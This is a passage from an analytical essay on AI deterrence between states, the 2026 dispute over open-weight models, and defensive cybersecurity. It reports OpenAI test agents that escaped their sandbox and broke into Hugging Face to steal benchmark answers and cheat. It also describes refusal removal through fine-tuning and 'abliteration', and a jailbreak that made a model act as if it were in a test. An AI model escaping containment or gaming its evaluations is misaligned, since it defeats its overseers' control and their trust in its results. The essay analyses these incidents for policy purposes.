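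Governments would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the threshold be a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that the change might be too fast for a rival to detect and stop. The change might instead be too gradual. If AI does 40% of a company's research this year and 50% next year, neither level looks like a reason for war. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training.

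In the model, waiting can hurt a state if the threat grows while the chance of stopping it shrinks. Suppose that early in the project, an attack's chance of success, p, is 0.5, but L is only 20 because dominance still seems remote. Halfway through, p is 0.4 and L is 70. Near the end, p is 0.2 and L is 100. The expected loss that an attack prevents is 10, then 28, then 20. If C stays at 30, this is never enough to justify an attack, so the state never attacks and its rival ends up dominant.

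Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They think governments could start with vague warnings and make them clearer through regular talks. Inspections would let governments set earlier and more precise thresholds. MIRI objects that this is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to threaten it.

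### Dispersed computing and private companies

A developer can make its project harder to stop by spreading the work over several sites. Suppose an attacker has to destroy all of them and has an independent 80% chance of destroying each. For n sites, the chance of stopping the project is

p = 0.8ⁿ

That gives 80% for one site and 33% for five. For six sites it is 26%, below the break-even point of 30%. Dispersal may help less than this, because the attacker might need to destroy only some of the sites to slow the project badly. But each extra strike also adds to the cost.

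Wildeford and Delaney mention other ways to protect a project, such as putting data centres underground or moving the training elsewhere after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres use so much hardware and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Powerful states could also block the supply chains for advanced chips for months or years. Better protection would take a long time and slow the developer down. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be right about the present, but a state that expects its rivals to attack has a strong reason to start building that protection.

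Successfully protecting AI projects from sabotage may increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that once projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat rests on missiles alone. The milder options in the table would no longer work, so rivals would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Private ownership also makes it harder for a foreign government to judge whether an American company's next model is a product or a national weapon. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic from its supply chain, which suggests that the company and the government do not act as one. But the NSA had reportedly begun using Mythos, and in June a government letter was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models within hours. Chinese analysts could reasonably conclude that the US government would take control of a decisive model no matter who had trained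 it.

If they instead saw the project as mainly commercial, L would fall. C would probably rise too, because many countries would condemn an attack on a civilian business. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training a model currently seems normal and legitimate, while bombing a data centre does not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand what is at stake. MIRI raises the further problem that a government may let its companies press ahead for fear that the country would lose its lead if it intervened. A threat to the government might then have little effect on the companies doing the work.

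### Secure against criminals, exposed to rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* also asks governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. Developers would therefore have to guard their weights well enough to stop criminals, but leave their projects open to spying and sabotage by rival states. This level of security is roughly RAND's SL3, the highest that Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly reached by late 2026, so the proposal would require security close to current levels.

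It is hard to expose a project only to the intended rivals. If Chinese intelligence can get in, Russian and North Korean hackers may get in too. A state that steals the weights could also lose them, as the NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit, and criminals could then use the model without breaking into the developer's network.

A developer can more easily prevent theft while remaining open to disruption if it keeps the weights on isolated, closely guarded machines but leaves the building, power lines and cooling equipment exposed to attack. But strict security would also keep out most spies and saboteurs, so rivals would know less about the project and have fewer ways to interfere short of physical attack. Governments could replace some of the lost information by letting inspectors measure electricity use and count chips, neither of which requires a copy of the weights. Without inspections or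 a similar measure, better protection against theft makes MAIM less stable.

### What sharing access would change

Stealing a rival's model could reduce a state's reason to attack. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing weights is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Wildeford and Delaney similarly suggest that China might stay competitive by stealing American models. Sharing a model would narrow the gap without theft.

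How much it narrows the gap depends on which of the four powers the rival gets. Suppose that reliable access to the leading model would cut the rival's expected loss from 100 to 40. If the United States offered China hosted access, China could run the model only until the United States withdrew it. Chinese officials might see a 50% chance of withdrawal in a crisis, when they would need the model most, and the sudden shutdown of Fable and Mythos gives them little reason to put the chance lower. Their expected loss would then be 70, halfway between 40 and 100. With p at 0.5 and C at 30, an attack would still prevent an expected loss of 35, which is more than C, so it would remain worthwhile.

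If the United States handed over the weights instead, it could not withdraw them, so L would stay at 40. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of only 20, and China would not attack. But China could use the model against American networks, pass it to others and remove its safeguards. Handing over the weights is therefore the form of sharing that does most to prevent an attack, but also the one the United States would find hardest to accept.

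Sharing one model may not be enough either. If the owner is using its newest systems to build better ones, the rival will worry about the next model, which it doesn't have. It would need continuing access to new versions, or evidence that the owner was not getting ahead. Likewise, the limits on chips and distillation that American officials use to protect their lead may keep Chinese developers further behind, but the wider gap also gives China more reason to fear American success.

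MIRI suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI. Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives that depend less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the model, a country that could survive a rival's success would have a lower L and less reason to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when a rival seemed about to overtake them, and favours mutual restraint and reassurance.

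### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the company's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reported that Iran was attacking several Gulf states in response to American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before.

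The drones knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article also reported that Iran had confirmed targeting Amazon's infrastructure. The outages affected banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

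The attacks were not an example of MAIM, because Iran was already at war and the known damage was to everyday services rather than to a project to build superintelligence. They still provide some evidence about p and C. Drones were enough to put large commercial data centres out of service, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such sites are vulnerable. Private ownership did not protect the data centres. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude. Iran could therefore have seen Amazon's computers as part of the American war effort. The military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

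However, the attacking country was already under bombardment, so it had less to fear from retaliation than China would have if it attacked a data centre in Texas during peacetime. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether China would do so. They also suggest a danger that the simple model leaves out. In a future war, one side might hit a data centre because it supports the other side's army, and the other side might think the purpose was to stop its most advanced AI project.

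Hendrycks and Khoja also used Iran as their comparison for MAIM. Years of sabotage and threats against its nuclear programme did not produce a lasting peace, and less than six months after they made the comparison, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The war may have had other causes, but the example does little to support the claim that sabotage brings stability.

### The US–China dialogue

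On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

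Hendrycks and Khoja want regular talks in which the two governments could explain which projects they find threatening. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, American officials could use the incident channel to explain what had happened before China decided how to respond. In the model, a believable explanation lowers q and makes a mistaken attack less likely.

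But talking does not let either government verify what the other tells it, and a state that was secretly close to superintelligence would have a strong reason to deny it. MIRI's alternative would move the threshold back to making advanced chips, or to gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. This would be easier to check, because inspectors can find a chip factory or a very large data centre more easily than they can judge how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing. However, both countries would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI and agree to limits well before they could see the danger.

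## Open release: the 2026 dispute over open-weight models

By mid-2026 Chinese developers were publishing the weights of their best models for anyone to download, though the United States would find it hard to give China the weights of its own. On 16 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised to release the weights by 27 July. K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation.

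Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published a letter on 24 July warning Washington against restricting open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, but eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners eventually did, so early access to Mythos had not persuaded them that they could do without open models.

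### The letter and Anthropic's reply

In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories first argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task. They also argued that customers can keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices.

On security, the signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The letter called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

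Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army, so a rule about published weights would not prevent this.

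Amodei's second fear was misuse. He thought open models might carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily restrict, monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be covered by such a ban. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

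Neither side wanted a ban, but they disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. The signatories wanted protections to come after harm had been demonstrated, while Amodei wanted testing before release to determine whether protections were needed. Waiting for harm can work for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it after the first serious incident, but thousands of people may already have copies of an open-weight model by then.

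Amodei's tests could still stop some open releases. Suppose a hosted model and an open one can both help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The hosted model's developer might pass by showing that its classifiers block such requests, but the open model's developer could not, because users can run the model without the classifiers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observed that a few people have proposed policies incompatible with open models, though they treat this as collateral damage. Amodei also conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

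Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with cheaper open models, while Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. OpenAI's position was less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report that both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Such lobbying would seem inconsistent with OpenAI's signature, but it would not strictly contradict Amodei, who denied seeking a ban on open models as a category.

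### The break-in at Hugging Face

Earlier in July, the break-in at Hugging Face had given the signatories a real example of a defender who needed an open model. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages and used it to get out. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they then broke into Hugging Face to find the benchmark's solutions and cheat on the test.

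When Hugging Face detected the intrusion, it knew none of this and had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. It first tried hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable according to CBS News, but their safeguards blocked the work because it meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, so the stolen passwords and other credentials in the log never left its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that AI let the company do in hours what would usually take days.

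The case is good evidence that a defender may urgently need a model that no provider can block. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct an attack, though it was not the best model. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Jake Moore of the security company ESET warned in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* that if safeguards hinder incident response, more companies will switch to models without them.

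But one investigation cannot show whether open release helps defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face is in the business of hosting open models and has the staff and computers to run a large one, which many hacking victims lack. The company itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The attack also came from a closed developer, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented it. The programmer antirez made this point in a reply to Amodei, arguing that the first serious AI incident will probably happen inside a leading company while it tests a new model. That is a good reason to supervise those companies more closely, but it is little help in predicting what criminals might do with an equally capable model they could download.

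### Would trusted access have been enough?

OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme for security researchers, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it could probably have used a model with looser safeguards to read the log. Anthropic's current Defense Access tier is meant for this kind of work, but a company that first applies during a break-in has to wait for approval while the intruder is still active.

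Vetting would not have solved the privacy problem, because Hugging Face would still have had to send a provider its attack logs and any credentials in them. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would unknowingly have sent evidence to the company whose models had attacked it. Availability was also a problem, since after June no customer could be sure that a hosted model would stay available through an emergency.

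A developer could instead install a closed model on a vetted customer's own machines, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov at the Pentagon. This would have met Hugging Face's needs for privacy and fewer refusals. But each installation increases the risk of a leak, and the Miqu case shows that a single employee of one customer can leak the weights. Hosted trusted access would be more useful than open weights or a local installation for a small company that cannot run a large model.

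### How far open models trail in hacking

The head start that Glasswing gave defenders depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that gap for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. It also ran the models through simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack it had used to test Mythos Preview.

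| Open model | Test | Nearest closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The open models also cost less. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had to work around only occasional refusals from DeepSeek, which it did by asking again.

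AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the results as a sign that models with enforceable safeguards have a shrinking lead. But in *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected that open models sometimes generalize less well than their scores suggest.

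Kimi K3 provided an early test of the April jump. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the hosted version before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 (11 steps), slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 (16 steps), which was released five months earlier, and not far behind April's version of Mythos Preview (22 steps). TechInformed pointed out that one completion does not show how reliably K3 could attack real companies.

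K3 did much worse at writing difficult exploits. The testers used ExploitBench, which contains 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. With their safeguards switched off, the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. K3 achieved it on none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

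A lag measured in months can hide a difference like this. When closed models improve slowly, a five-month-old model may be nearly as good as the latest. After a jump like April's, a model that old may be unable to write the complete exploits that the latest can. These results suggest that Glasswing's head start over open models had not ended by late July, at least for the hardest work. They don't show how long it lasted after that, and anyone with the weights could train K3 further.

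### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models and other existing tools. This is a better test than asking only whether an open model can help an attacker, because a search engine can too.

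In Kapoor and colleagues' method, an assessor names a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on misuse, they found that most of it did not establish how much risk open models added.

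The method partly answers the complaint that nobody can recall a release. If three similar models are already public, a fourth gives attackers little they don't already have. If other developers will publish an equal model in five months, the release mainly gives attackers a five-month head start. The objection about monitoring is also somewhat weaker if attackers already have an unmonitored model, but less so when a provider's monitoring has caught people, as Anthropic's has.

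OpenAI considered marginal risk when deciding whether to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could make the model dangerous through further training, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. To find out, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI took the attacker's role. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), assumed an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

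They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it on specialist biology questions, with access to a web browser, and on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The biology training worked better than the hacking training, partly because the released model had refused many of the biology questions. The altered model scored slightly above OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the others. It was somewhat better at biology than other open models, but on most tests an existing open model already came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

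The hacking training improved the model little, and it still performed worse than o3. No model tested could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small and published the weights. Its researchers had not given rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could do, because they had no examples of real, previously unknown flaws to train on and used fairly simple tools.

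In biology, they compared the altered model with a version of o3 that would not refuse, to represent what an attacker could get from the public model through jailbreaks. But OpenAI can block a jailbreak or close an account, so that version overestimates what attackers already had. The comparison with other open models is a better measure of marginal risk.

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose an amateur has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack, and each new open model adds one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, but after ten releases the chance is 12%. A government therefore also needs a limit on the total risk. Rapid progress since 2025 makes this a practical concern. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack less than a year after every model in OpenAI's study failed on the study's simulated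 networks. The two tests used different networks, but OpenAI's were mostly easy.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

Someone who wants an open model without refusals can often download one that another user has already altered. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals have been removed. A developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model than to rely on refusals.

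O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the effect of filtering material related to biological weapons out of training data. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8% of the total. A less strict version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without the filters. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other tests.

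The researchers next tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000. Training on unrelated text, which quickly undid another leading defence, also failed to give the filtered models this knowledge.

However, a filtered model could answer the questions if the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence prevented this, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That point is less reassuring if a stronger model could combine dozens of passages into a plan.

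The attack was also cheap. It took 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI had imagined an attacker with a budget thousands of times larger. OpenAI's experience also suggests that partial filtering may not do much. The company had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without that reduction.

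Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant, but finding software flaws depends on the same understanding of code that makes the assistant useful. Developers must also be willing to filter, and a company that wants the highest scores in biology has little reason to remove the data unless customers or regulators insist.

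### When more capability helps defenders

The signatories and Amodei disagreed about whether wide access favours defence. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had studied a general form of this question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, extra investment helps attackers at first but helps defenders once both sides have invested enough.

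A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before an attacker can use it. The attacker can then expect to have

100 × p × (1 − p)

usable flaws. With weak tools, both sides find few flaws and rarely the same ones, so better tools give the attacker more to use. With very good tools, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does.

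In practice defenders don't repair everything. If they repair only a share s of what they find, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − s × p) usable flaws. Early in Glasswing, open-source maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious bugs Anthropic had sent them, so a figure of 15% shows what slow repair can do:

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything they find | Usable flaws if they repair 15% |
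|---|---|---|
| Both sides 10% | 9 | 10 |
| Both sides 50% | 25 | 46 |
| Both sides 90% | 9 | 78 |
| Defender 90%, attacker 10% | 1 | 9 |

When repairs are slow, better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker. The trend reverses only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. The last row represents restricted access, where only the defender has the better tool. Defenders do best in this row in both columns, but the advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model.

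The model leaves out one advantage of sharing. If both sides use the same open AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first and repairs quickly can leave the attacker few to exploit. This supports the signatories in the case of a company like Mozilla, but it helps much less for volunteers with a long backlog or a hospital that installs updates once a year. For them, money for repairs may matter more than access to another AI model.

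Biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking. Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. The best counterargument is that an attacker also needs a laboratory and practical skill. In 2025, OpenAI's maliciously trained model fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. That barrier may be weakening, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. A sensible policy could therefore restrict biological knowledge in open models more than hacking knowledge, especially since filtering seems better suited to biology.

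### What outsiders can inspect

The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, where many programmers can read the code and correct mistakes. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights and see what they do, as a programmer can with a line of code. Researchers can still learn more with the weights than without them. One AISI team sometimes needs access to weights for its safety research, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Tests for hidden loyalties also work better with the weights, though they work best with the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release.

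Finding a problem in an open-weight model doesn't ensure that every copy gets fixed. The security company Mindgard spent a week on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, and got it to produce instructions for bombs and nerve agents by leading it to respond as if it were in a test environment. Mindgard told CBS News that it had warned Moonshot and received no reply. Even if Moonshot corrected the weights, people could keep using the old version. Supervised access to a closed model's weights would give selected researchers much of the same benefit as open release, but they would depend on the company they were examining.

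### Can anyone cut off an open model?

June's order against Anthropic made independence from suppliers a stronger selling point for open models. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* described new interest in these models among companies that had lost Fable overnight. It also reported that on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, the combined usage share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so price probably mattered more than fear of a shutdown.

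Governments cannot control every copy of a published model, but they can stop developers from releasing the next one. Chinese developers supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* Their government has sent mixed signals. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. In October, however, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some large models.

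China's proposed export controls set thresholds for AI models that include training with 10²⁶ calculations, having at least two trillion parameters and ranking among the world's top ten (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Hosted access to certain services would be exempt. Under such a rule, a foreign company could use the best Chinese models only as long as Beijing and the developer allowed it, the position Anthropic's foreign customers were in last June. The draft was open for comment until 15 November.

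A company that has already downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it under any of these rules. It might be good enough for summarising claims letters for years, but a model that was good at defending a network in July could be badly outdated by the following summer. Open weights therefore protect users better from a sudden shutdown than from gradually losing access to the newest capabilities. Banning only particular Chinese models, as the White House reportedly prefers, would have a similar effect on American companies that obey the law.

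### Openness and monopoly

The signatories also wanted to keep AI from becoming concentrated in a few hands. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a single group is less likely to get far enough ahead to monopolize very advanced AI if developers share their science and code. But sharing also reduces the leading developer's head start. A developer with a 12-month lead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first, but not if sharing cuts that lead to two months. Bostrom therefore thought openness about safety methods was easier to defend than openness about how to build more capable systems.

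Publishing weights shares less than Bostrom had in mind. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 still lacks what it takes to train its successor, as would a thief who stole the weights. Open weights therefore spread the power to use AI more widely than the power to create it. They would also give the public only limited protection against company leaders who kept a much stronger model for themselves, since it would have only the older one.

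The effects of open release depend partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and argued that this would limit the threat of an open model taking over if the leading companies had their own systems under control. The same lead would also protect a company that wanted to abuse it. A shorter lag would make such abuse harder, but it would also give the volunteers who maintain public software less time to fix flaws before attackers could download a model that finds them.
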